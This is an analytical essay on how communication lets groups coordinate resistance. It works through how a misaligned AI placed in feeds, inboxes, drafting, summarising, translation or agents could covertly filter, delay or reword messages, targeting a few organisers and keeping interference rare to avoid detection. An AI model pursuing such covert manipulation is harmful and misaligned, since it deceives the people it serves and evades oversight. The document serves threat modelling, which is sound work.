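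Mobile phones have had a similar effect in Africa, but mainly during economic downturns. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Manacorda and Tesei combined maps of phone coverage across the continent from 1998 to 2012 with records of protests. To separate the effect of phones from that of local wealth, they used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage. Phones made little difference in better times but increased protest during downturns, when people had more to complain about and less income to lose by protesting.

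Manacorda and Tesei found two reasons for the effect. People with phones responded more strongly to bad economic conditions, which suggests they were better informed. They also responded more strongly to protest by the people around them, which suggests phones helped them coordinate.

Both studies measure protest, which does not always succeed. Neither isolates cases in which a government had bought off part of the opposition, so they provide evidence that communication helps solve the problem of trust but much less evidence about the problem of motive.

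### When a large turnout keeps people at home

Learning that many others plan to protest does not always make people more likely to join. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with university students in Hong Kong before a pro-democracy march in 2016. They asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to see there. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, while those who learned that it would be lower became more likely to go.

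This is the opposite of what happens in a stag hunt, probably because of free-riding. In the two-group game, each group knows that resistance will fail unless it joins. But a student deciding whether to join a march of thousands can expect the march to succeed or fail whether or not they go, and will share in any gains even if they stay home.

An invented example shows how the same news can have either effect. Suppose there are ten groups, and a revolt succeeds if at least five join. Success gives every group 5 points, and joining takes 1 point from each group that joins. A selfish group should join only if there is more than a 1 in 5 chance that exactly four of the other nine will join, because that is the only case in which its help decides the outcome.

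| Chance that each other group joins | Chance that one more group decides the outcome | Best choice for a selfish group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | Stay at home |
| 45% | 26% | Join |
| 70% | 7% | Stay at home |

With 20 percent support, the revolt will probably fail even if the group joins, and with 70 percent it will probably succeed without the group. An honest report that raised the group's estimate of support from 20 to 45 percent would lead it to join, but one that raised the estimate from 45 to 70 percent would lead it to stay out. Someone who wanted to weaken the revolt could therefore either exaggerate or understate its support.

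More detailed communication can overcome this kind of free-riding. If exactly five of the ten groups agree to act, each knows that the revolt will fail if it stays out, so none can safely leave the work to the others. The eleven customers who agree to refuse a monopoly contract are in the same position. A headcount cannot prevent free-riding in this way, because people learn from it how many others will come, but not that the plan depends on them.

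The Hong Kong result is compatible with the findings from Russia and Africa. Enikolopov and colleagues and Manacorda and Tesei compared places with more and less access to a communication channel. The Hong Kong students already had phones and social networks, and the experimenters changed only what they believed about turnout. Communication also lets people agree on a time and place, persuade their friends and promise to go together. Free-riding is likely to be strongest at a large, familiar march, where one more person makes little difference, and weakest where a plan needs a few particular people.

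### From three students to a population

The laboratory results come from very small groups. *Communication, leadership and coordination failure* reviews research on the minimum effort game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the person who does least. Coordination fails more often when more people play and when the gain from working together is small relative to the effort. The benefits of communication also depend on how costly and how clear the messages are. Communication should therefore help a movement of thousands, with slow or ambiguous messages, less than it helps three students who can communicate perfectly in a laboratory.

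Whether each player is a team or an individual seems to matter less. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) had groups play as the leader and as each responder. Resistance and divide-and-conquer offers were as common as when individuals played, and communication again helped responders resist. This somewhat supports treating an organisation that makes decisions collectively as a single player, but not treating a scattered population that way.

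The stakes were also low. Students in Cason and Mui's American sessions typically earned 25 to 40 US dollars, and a failed challenge could only reduce their earnings a little. A beneficiary who faced prison would need to care much more about the victim before joining a challenge. But the laboratory also lacked several things that make people resist. The players received neutral instructions, had no shared cause, and could not turn to friends or family for support. People who know they are being robbed may also be angrier than people who lose money in a game. The low stakes made resistance more likely while the other differences made it less likely, so the 58 percent reached with free conversation is a poor forecast for any real revolt. Comparing the conditions is more informative, because they all shared the same artificial setting.

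The more serious limitation for predicting what a hostile AI could do is that nobody tampered with the messages. Cason and Mui planned to study leaders who could pay for a chance to read the messages, but even those leaders would not alter them.

Cutting a communication channel could at most remove the benefit it had added. Among strangers playing a single round, that would mean a drop from 58 percent with free conversation to about 7 percent with no communication. Tampering with messages could leave people worse off than having no communication, because a victim who received a forged promise would probably challenge alone and end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

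## Where AI systems already stand between people

An AI can tamper with a message only if it handles the message somewhere between the writer and the reader. AI systems already handle messages at seven such points. The table traces a message from group B to group A, "we will resist on Friday if you join us", on the assumption that the AI at each point is trying to stop the two groups from coordinating.

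| What the AI does | What it has access to | What it can change | Could B, the sender, notice? | Could A, the receiver, notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a social media feed | Posts, and how each user reacted to earlier ones | Who sees the post, and when | Hardly, since posts fail to spread for many reasons | No, since A doesn't know what is missing |
| Moderates posts | Posts, complaints and account histories | Whether the post and B's account stay up | Yes, if the post disappears | Only by looking for it |
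| Sorts an inbox | The sender, subject and text of each email | Whether A sees the message in time | Only if A's silence seems odd | Yes, by checking the spam folder |
| Drafts or edits | B's instructions, and often the conversation so far | The wording B sends | Yes, by rereading the draft | No |
| Summarises | The whole message or conversation | What A reads | No | Yes, by opening the original |
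| Translates | The whole message | What A reads | Only if B knows A's language | Only if A knows B's language or gets a second translation |
| Acts as an agent on a user's device | Whatever the user lets it open | Almost anything, including what it sends in the user's name | On B's device, by checking sent messages | On A's device, by checking what arrived, unless the agent deleted it |

A social media feed shows each user a small selection of the available posts, usually chosen by ranking software that predicts which ones the user will respond to. Every user gets a different selection, so two users who compare phones and find different posts have no reason to suspect anything. Platforms often notify the author when they remove a post, which makes removal easier to spot. Showing the post to fewer people can have much the same effect without a notice.

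Ranking and inbox sorting don't change B's words, so nobody can produce a false message as evidence. A missing email looks like an ordinary spam filter mistake. But because the original email survives, a phone call before Friday asking whether A got it can undo the damage.

An AI that drafts, summarises or translates messages can change their wording, and people can detect the change only by comparing two versions. Group B can compare a draft with what B meant to say, although drafting may also influence what B thinks. Group A can compare a summary with the original, but people ask for summaries to avoid reading originals. Translations are harder to check because the groups need them only when they don't share a language. If an AI weakened B's promise in translation, both groups would still think they had understood each other. A second translation program would expose the change, unless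 the same AI ran both.

An agent, an AI that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, can combine several of these positions. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched agents called dots. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese summary of the launch, a dot runs around the clock with its own computer and browser in the cloud, and users can also let it operate their own working environment. An agent with that access could read B's message, summarise it for A, draft A's answer and send it. It could also read encrypted messages once A's device had decrypted them.

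One person's choice to use such tools can affect everyone in a conversation. 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a report on the same event, lists features that let people bring ChatGPT into the workplace chat services Slack and Teams, and a plug-in for meetings. If one member of an opposition group brings an assistant into a shared discussion, it may gain access to what the others wrote, even though they didn't choose to use it.

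### How much communication AI handles

The best-known figures are user counts. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two totals can't be added because many people use both. They are also a poor measure of how often AI stands between people, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe isn't using it to communicate with anyone else.

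*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025 and found that writing was one of the three most common topics. Requests to write personal messages or other communication made up about 8 percent of use. Another 10.6 percent was editing or criticising text that the user supplied, and 4.5 percent was translation. Users were then sending ChatGPT roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, so 8 percent is about 200 million requests a day for help with communication. Fewer messages than that probably reached another person, because one email can take several requests and some drafts go unsent.

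Writing remained one of the leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September, shows that writing is more common in work messages than in others. Both sources exclude accounts that organisations manage for their staff, so they probably miss much office email.

Surveys suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of US adults sometimes write with AI. In Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations*, a survey of 993 people in mid-2025, 45 percent used AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts. Only a tenth said they did not use AI in their personal lives, which suggests that most of the sample were already AI users. Ipsos found that 59 percent of American AI users had used it to write or edit text. But Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S.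 adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 51 percent of US adults did not use chatbots at all in February 2026.

Researchers can also look for traces of AI in the text itself. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18 percent of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies. The share was as much as 24 percent in corporate press releases, nearly 14 percent in United Nations press releases and just under 10 percent in small firms' job advertisements. Of these, the complaints most resemble an opposition's messages, because the consumers are objecting to how a more powerful organisation has treated them.

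Liang and colleagues saw the growth of AI writing level off in 2024 and could not tell whether people had stopped adopting AI or its writing had become harder to recognise. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found no such plateau on public web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, they sampled more than five million pages, corrected for the detection software's errors, and estimated that 24 percent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

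AI text was most common on the sites with the fewest links from important sites, a group that includes local organisations, small businesses and personal sites. It appeared on 27.5 percent of their pages, compared with 11.6 percent of pages on the most central sites. Local groups may therefore rely on AI more than large institutions do when they address the public, though web pages may not reflect how people write private messages.

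AI drafting leaves traces in the text that other people read. Summaries and rankings usually don't, because each recipient gets a private result. This makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how many messages they affect. Ranking and spam filtering probably affect far more messages than chatbots do, since large social networks and email services apply them to nearly everyone by default. But many of these systems are narrow statistical programs that score one item at a time. They can bury a message by mistake or because their operator configured them to, but they don't pursue goals of their own. To control which messages they bury, a misaligned AI would have to replace them, take them over or write their code.

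Far fewer people use agents than chatbots so far. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office tasks and programming, have more than 35 million weekly users. That is about 3 percent of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, and many of those 35 million may never let an agent handle their messages.

### What an AI would need to use these positions

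An AI with access to only one service could rarely keep A and B apart, because they could try another. Suppose, for illustration, that B sends its promise to A by three independent routes, and A needs to receive it only once. An AI that controls half of all routes has a 1 in 8 chance of controlling all three. The chance rises to about one half if it controls 80 percent of routes, and to 86 percent if it controls 95 percent. To block messages among a whole population, an AI would therefore need to control nearly every channel.

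Real communication routes are often less independent than they look. Email, a social network and a messaging app may all run on the same phone, and an agent that can operate the phone controls all three. One company may also run several of the services. Google, for example, makes a chatbot, an email service, a video platform and the operating system on most of the world's phones.

The AI would not have to reach everybody, either. In the exclusive-contract example, the tenth customer's choice decided whether the other nine could defeat the monopoly. A real movement may similarly depend on a few organisers who keep its factions in touch. An AI that handled messages for 20 such organisers could do more damage than one that handled messages for a million other people, if it could identify the organisers.

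The systems in these positions would also need to work towards the same goal. Copies of one model are most likely to do this, because a fault in training affects all of them and a company may put the same model into many products. But a copy that sorts one person's inbox does not automatically have access to what another copy is writing for someone else. The copies would have to exchange messages, which could leave records, or each work out separately what to do. They would face a coordination problem, because a copy that interfered alone might be caught and lead the company to withdraw them all.

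An AI that secretly alters messages is more likely to be caught the more of them it alters. Suppose each alteration has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed and proven. An AI that altered 100 messages would have a 99 percent chance of escaping detection, but after 100,000 alterations its chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. It is therefore much safer for the AI to interfere with a few organisers than with a whole population. Changing how posts are ranked would also be safer than changing their wording, because people expect feeds to be unpredictable.

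Operators are more likely than users to catch an AI altering messages, since they can store its inputs and outputs and compare them. Privacy protections may reduce this advantage. 赛博禅心's list of OpenAI launches includes a service that checks for safety problems without storing the content. Such a service protects users from a company or government that wants to search old conversations, but it may also leave fewer records for anyone investigating whether an AI altered a message.

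### Whether one AI could control enough channels

The case that AI will occupy most communication channels rests largely on competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that organisations which keep humans in charge will lose out to those that hand decisions to cheaper and faster AI. It predicts a similar shift in culture, with people increasingly relying on AI to select, interpret and personalise what they read. As more social life passes through these systems, people who refuse to use them will lose contact with others and may be unable to reach some parts of culture. The paper also warns that AI could give states unprecedented influence over how people think and behave, making it harder for citizens to coordinate.

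This argument depends on AI continuing to improve and spread. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. Even if that assumption holds, the AI systems in different communication channels might not be the same system. Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence without AI systems coordinating to seek power. Their argument supports the claim that people will depend on AI to communicate, but it does not show that the systems would act together against an opposition.

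Something else would have to bring the channels under common control. A government could require every platform to use one approved system for moderation or translation. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that depends on taxes from AI profits to have little incentive to represent its citizens, so it might worry less about their objections to such a rule. Or one company's model could become so much better than the rest that most services adopted it. A small group inside that company could train the model to secretly serve the group's interests, and it would do so in every service that used it.

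The chatbot market, by contrast, has recently become less concentrated. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore of how Americans divided their requests among seven AI assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70 to 50 percent between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. Comscore did not disclose its margins of error, but a change of that size suggests that users can switch quickly. Together, the two assistants still handled 80 percent of requests, down from 87 percent.

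Counting chatbots may also overstate the variety of models, because other companies build the same models into their own products, and two apps with different names may send a message to the same model. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute for outside software developers and other direct customers, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

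Several factors nevertheless make it harder for a single actor to control communication. Rival companies would profit from exposing tampering by a competitor's model. Governments that distrust one another are unlikely to let the same foreign system run their communications. Organisations often take years to change how they work, even when better software is available. People can still talk through services that use little AI or run a model on their own computers. If several misaligned systems emerged, they might have different goals, and one could gain by revealing what another was doing.

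Competing companies could still produce models with similar faults, because they train on much of the same text. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, defensive personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered later training data, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm from this small, and having similar personalities is far from having a common plan, but the example shows that a trait can spread between models without any agreement between their makers.

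On present evidence, one misaligned AI looks unlikely to control nearly every communication channel unless a government imposes a single system or one developer gains a very large lead. Competition between companies gives much less protection against interference with a few chosen people. If the organisers of two groups all use the same company's email, documents and assistant, a rival company helps them only if they also talk through its services.

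## Filtering: stopping messages from becoming common knowledge

An AI that sorts or delivers messages can weaken a resistance by withholding a few of them, even if it never writes anything false. This can do much more harm than leaving a few people uninformed, because when people know that messages sometimes go missing, those who receive a message have to wonder who else got it.

### Two generals and a messenger

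Computer scientists study an extreme version of this doubt, called the two generals problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised it in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) describe two divisions of an army camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

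Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet. B therefore sends the messenger back with a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know whether A got the confirmation, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A must now confirm the confirmation, but then A doesn't know whether that message arrived.

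No number of confirmations is enough. If any plan worked, there would be one that needed the fewest messages. It would need at least one, because otherwise B would never learn of the attack. The general who sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, the other general would have to attack even if that message were lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that any correct plan guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

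This is true even on a night when the messenger gets through every time, because the possibility of capture is enough. Unlike the generals, though, few real opponents of a ruler demand certainty. In the earlier example of a ruler who robs two groups, each group needed only a one-third chance that the other would resist.

### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein replaced certainty with probabilities in his 1989 electronic mail game. In a version with groups A and B, the palace guard is present with probability 0.51 and away with probability 0.49, the odds used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. A revolt always fails if the guard is present, and only A can see whether it has left. If it has, A's computer emails B, B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Suppose the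 network loses one message in ten. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 2, which makes each group's resistance threshold 2/3.

1. If B has received nothing, the guard is probably still there. The chance that the guard has left and A's email went missing is only about 9 percent, so B submits.
2. If A has sent its email but received no confirmation, either the email went missing (a 10 percent chance beforehand) or the confirmation did (9 percent). The chance that B has the news is therefore 9/19, or 47 percent. B will submit if it has heard nothing, so A's chance of getting help is at most 47 percent. That is below 2/3, so A submits.
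3. If B has confirmed A's email but heard nothing more, the same arithmetic gives a 53 percent chance that A never got the confirmation. In that case A submits, as step 2 showed, so B submits too.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next message, and to every message after that.

The groups therefore never resist, even if their computers have exchanged twenty messages. *Faulty Communication* shows that this also holds when the timing is more realistic, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A movement that holds many local meetings but never one for everyone could face the same problem.

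The argument depends on a high threshold. If the penalty for resisting is only 1, the threshold is 1/3 and the reasoning fails at step 2, because a 47 percent chance of help is enough for A. The groups then have an equilibrium in which A resists whenever the guard leaves and B resists whenever it hears that the guard has left. Rubinstein assumed that a player loses more by acting alone than it gains from joint success, which puts the threshold above one half.

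Even with a high threshold, few people would stay home after twenty confirmations. The argument works only if A expects B to give up over one missing receipt, because B expects A to do the same, and so on back to the first email. People who follow only two or three of these steps, or who doubt that others follow more, will often act on a few confirmations.

Groups can also coordinate better by sending fewer confirmations. Suppose B's computer sends none. A then puts the chance that B has the news at 90 percent, above 2/3, and B knows that A is coming once it hears from A, so both can resist. If A expects a confirmation and none arrives, A's estimate falls from 90 to 47 percent. An AI could exploit this by delivering every call to act and deleting only the replies. If B acts on the call alone, B will set out while A stays at home.

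### Ten people who need one another

In a larger group, each person has to worry about more messages. Suppose ten people receive a call to act together. Everyone who receives it joins if the chance of success is at least 1/3. Only participants gain from success, so no one can free-ride.

Suppose the plan needs all ten people, and each message arrives with probability 0.88, independently of the rest. For someone who has received the call, the chance that the other nine have too is 0.88⁹, or about 0.32. That is just below 1/3, so the receiver stays at home, and so does everybody else. If each message arrived with probability 0.89, the chance would be about 0.35 and everyone who received the call would go, so losing one more message in every hundred is enough to stop the attempt.

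| People the plan needs, out of ten | Chance that enough others got the call, if 12% of messages go missing | Share of messages that must go missing before receivers stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | About 12% |
| 9 | 70% | About 24% |
| 8 | 92% | About 35% |

A plan that can succeed without two of its members can therefore survive about three times as much filtering. However, the organisers must find more people than they need, and if people who stay at home also share the gains, having these spare members brings back free-riding.

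These figures assume that the receivers know how many messages go missing. If they don't, they will set out anyway, and the filter will make the attempt fail instead of preventing it. An AI that secretly stops one message defeats a plan that needs all ten people. To defeat a plan that needs eight, it has to stop three, and the seven people who still get the message will take the risk and fail. People who fail may be punished and become less willing to try again.

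### When everyone knows but nobody knows that others know

An AI may not need to keep people uninformed to weaken their ability to coordinate. Halpern and Moses illustrate the difference between private and public knowledge with a puzzle about muddy children. In the two-child version, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy.

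The first time, both answer no. Alice can now reason that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have realised that he was the muddy child. Since he answered no, she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time. Without the announcement, Alice would have learned nothing from Bob's first answer, because he would have had no way to work out that he was muddy. Halpern and Moses point out that the father would not have helped by secretly telling each child the same thing.

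In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies help people coordinate because everyone in the crowd can see that the others are watching too. He also studied how common knowledge depends on who talks to whom.

A small example shows why the pattern of conversations matters. Ann, Ben, Carl and Dan will each protest only if they are sure that at least three people will take part. When two of them talk, each learns that the other is willing, and everyone knows who talks to whom. Suppose first that they talk in a ring: Ann with Ben, Ben with Carl, Carl with Dan, and Dan with Ann. Each now knows of three willing people, counting themselves, but they all stay at home. Ann knows that Ben and Dan are willing, but not whether Carl is. If Carl were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing people and would stay at home, so Ann can't be sure that Ben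 will protest.

Now suppose that Ann, Ben and Carl all talk to one another, and Dan talks only to Carl. There are still four conversations, but Ann, Ben and Carl each know that there are three of them and that the other two know it too, so they can go ahead.

An AI could therefore deliver true information and still prevent a protest, by keeping people from learning it together. It could show the same call to a thousand users but hide the replies and the number of people who had seen it. It could also show each user the call at a different time, so that friends were less likely to discuss it. All thousand would know about the protest, but each might think that hardly anyone else did. A group chat is better at creating common knowledge, as long as its members trust that everyone's screen shows the same messages.

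### What human censors remove

Chinese censors seem to worry more about people acting together than about what people think of the government. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could read most of them. They then checked repeatedly to see which posts had disappeared. Censors removed about 13 percent of posts, usually within 24 hours, and harsh criticism of the government did not make removal more likely.

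Censors removed posts about events that might bring people together offline. King and colleagues identified 87 sudden surges in discussion. During surges about protests or similar events, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During surges about government policy, the share was about 1 point lower.

The censors removed posts on both sides of an issue, and even posts that had nothing to do with politics. After the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation led to panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed a large share of the posts about it. On one local website, they removed every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported. King and colleagues think the likely reason was his record of organising people.

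Censors typically removed 3 to 5 percent of posts outside the surges, so they removed roughly 30 percent during a surge about collective action. Suppose calls to act disappeared at that rate before anyone could read them. The ten people in the example would then go if the plan needed eight of them, but stay home if it needed nine. Many real posts were online for hours before censors removed them, so the loss to readers was smaller.

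This method could not detect posts that websites blocked before publication. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own. Writing about a collective-action event instead of another current topic raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Again, whether a post supported or criticised the government made no clear difference.

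Software held back 40 percent of the posts for review, and 63 percent of those never appeared. But the software mostly matched keywords, and it was so inaccurate that it contributed almost nothing to the extra censorship of posts about collective action. It held back slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticized it. Human censors corrected its mistakes. King and colleagues estimated that Chinese internet firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, based on a software company's advice on how many a site should hire.

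Language models can now do much of that reading. They can recognise a call to meet that contains no forbidden words, and judge a post in seconds instead of a day. Obedient models also reduce a ruler's dependence on human censors, who may refuse orders or talk about them. The 2013 study drew partly on conversations with people in and near the censorship system. A misaligned AI might not need human censors at all.

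### Blocking that everyone can see

Censorship doesn't have to be complete to work. Margaret Roberts, who took part in both studies, argued in 2018 that people are impatient, so even a small delay or fee greatly reduces how much censored information they read, especially if they don't notice the censorship. An Open Technology Fund discussion of China includes the same argument about measures that make information harder, but not impossible, to reach. People in China can get round the national firewall with a virtual private network, which connects them through a computer abroad, but researchers have estimated that only 3 to 15 percent of Chinese internet users evade the firewall.

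Suddenly blocking a popular service can lead people to get around censorship. On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. In a single day, one VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. About half of the people who had been posting on Instagram from mainland China kept posting. According to the Open Technology Fund account, these users could have downloaded a VPN earlier but did so only after the block. The software also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. Most of the new Twitter users followed entertainers and athletes, but within days some were discussing the Hong Kong protests.

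The block on Instagram interrupted a habit, and some people learned to evade censorship to keep it. They were not rushing to see something because the government had banned it, since Instagram lost about half of its users. A crisis can also motivate people to evade censorship. In *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that people who followed the news more closely during the pandemic also came across sensitive political information unrelated to it.

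Shutting down the whole network is more drastic. Early on 28 January 2011, after three days of protest, the Egyptian government cut off the internet and mobile phones. Hassanpour (2017) argues in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* that this made the unrest worse. Protests that had been concentrated around Tahrir Square broke out across Cairo and had overwhelmed the police by 6 p.m. Two of his reasons, quoted by CBS News from an earlier paper, are that the shutdown drew in people who had taken no interest in politics and that it forced people to communicate in person, which brought more of them onto the streets. Gerbaudo reached a similar conclusion in *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’* after interviewing 15 middle-class Egyptian activists.

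But one day in one country is weak evidence. The 28th was a Friday, when many Egyptians attend midday prayers, and activists had already called for mass protests that day. The crowds might have spread across the city even if the network had stayed on.

Hassanpour's explanation nevertheless fits the theory of common knowledge. A shutdown is in effect a public announcement by the government, because everybody loses phone service at once and can tell that their neighbours have lost it too. People who had not heard about the protests learn that something serious is happening, and they know that others have learned it.

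Governments continue to shut down the internet. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The Wire reports that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into 2026, and Rosson and Anthonio's *Deliberately forgotten* (2026) finds that shutdowns with no end date are becoming more common every year. In October 2026, authorities cut off the internet in parts of Delhi during a protest against alleged irregularities in the revision of electoral rolls, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026).

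These counts don't show that shutdowns prevent protest. Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026) notes that armed conflict was the most common trigger for the third year in a row, and Access Now finds that governments also use shutdowns to hide killings. But if shutdowns reliably backfired, as Egypt's may have, governments would probably use them less. A long shutdown may help a ruler more than a short one, because it alerts people to the crisis only once but keeps them cut off from one another for longer.

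### Delay that nobody notices

An AI can delay a few chosen messages without revealing that it has interfered. Suppose the ten people plan to act on Friday at noon, and the plan needs eight of them. An organiser sends the call on Wednesday, and the AI holds three of the messages until Friday evening. Seven people turn up and fail. The organiser's records show ten sent messages, and all ten eventually arrive. The seven may decide that the other three lost their nerve, and trust them less next time.

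A network shutdown affects millions of people who have no interest in the revolt, and some of them will look for a way around it. Delaying three messages doesn't disrupt anyone's routine, and it costs a ruler much less because banks and shops can keep using the network.

Selective delay can still leave evidence. If 99 percent of messages normally arrive on time, the chance that three or more out of ten will be late by accident is about 1 in 9,000. Ten people who met afterwards, compared their phones and found three late messages would have good reason to suspect interference. If the plan had needed all ten people, the AI could have defeated it by delaying one message, and the chance of at least one accidental delay is nearly 10 percent. Slack therefore also protects a plan by forcing the AI to delay more messages, which makes the interference harder to explain as bad luck.

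Harmless test messages would reveal little, because an AI that can read them can let them through and delay only real calls to act. Delays are even harder to detect in a social media feed, because people expect feeds to be unpredictable.

People can make delay less effective by agreeing in advance what silence means. The ten could meet at a fixed time every week and agree to visit anyone who is absent. They could also agree to gather in a particular square if the network goes down, which would turn a shutdown into a signal to act. But an AI that delays three messages gives them no such signal. People also can't plan for everything. If the ruler makes an unexpected offer on Tuesday that expires on Wednesday, people who meet only on Fridays will have to rely on messages.

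## Shaping: altering what people say and how they read each other

An AI that delivers every message on time can still change what people learn from those messages. It can change the sender's words as they write, change the summary or translation that the receiver reads, or privately advise each side on what to do. Suppose B wants to send A this promise: "We will be at the gate at noon on Friday. If you come, we will not turn back." After reading it, A would put the chance that B will resist at 60 percent, well above A's threshold of 1/3.

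A drafting assistant could suggest "We hope to be at the gate on Friday and would welcome your support", and B might send this polite version without noticing that it no longer promises to come. A summariser could tell A that B is considering a protest. A translator working into German would need to add only one word, writing "Wir kommen wohl" ("we are probably coming") instead of "Wir kommen" ("we are coming"). An adviser could leave the message unchanged but remind A how often such plans fall through. A will stay at home if any of these leaves it thinking there is a 30 percent chance that B will come.

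An AI could also make B seem hostile, which matters most when the ruler has paid A. In the earlier example, if A had been paid and valued the ruler's defeat as much as 3 extra units for itself, it would resist if B was at least 1/2 likely to resist. Suppose B writes, "You took his money while he robbed us, but we still want you beside us on Friday." A summary saying that B accuses A of taking the ruler's money would be accurate but would leave out the invitation. If the summary lowered the value A puts on the ruler's defeat from 3 to 2.5, A's threshold would rise to 2/3. At a value of 2, A would resist only if it were certain that B would too.

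### Changing the sender's words

Writing assistants can change what people write and what they think afterwards. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it was good for society. An assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

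In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. The assistants shifted the opinions in the posts by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people normally differ, and the opinions in the survey by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistants also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post. Even among people who disagreed with their assistant, only 30 percent noticed that its suggestions were one-sided.

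*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Biased suggestions moved opinions about standardised testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments in a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

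*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a partial explanation. People who write with an AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging and extending the AI's. This could harm group B more than a badly worded letter would. If hedged suggestions make B less sure of its own plan, the vague promise will accurately describe B's weaker commitment, and B won't catch the change by rereading the letter. The effect on a real plan would probably be smaller, since the participants wrote about public issues, not something they had already decided to do. The experiments also measured opinions only shortly after the writing.

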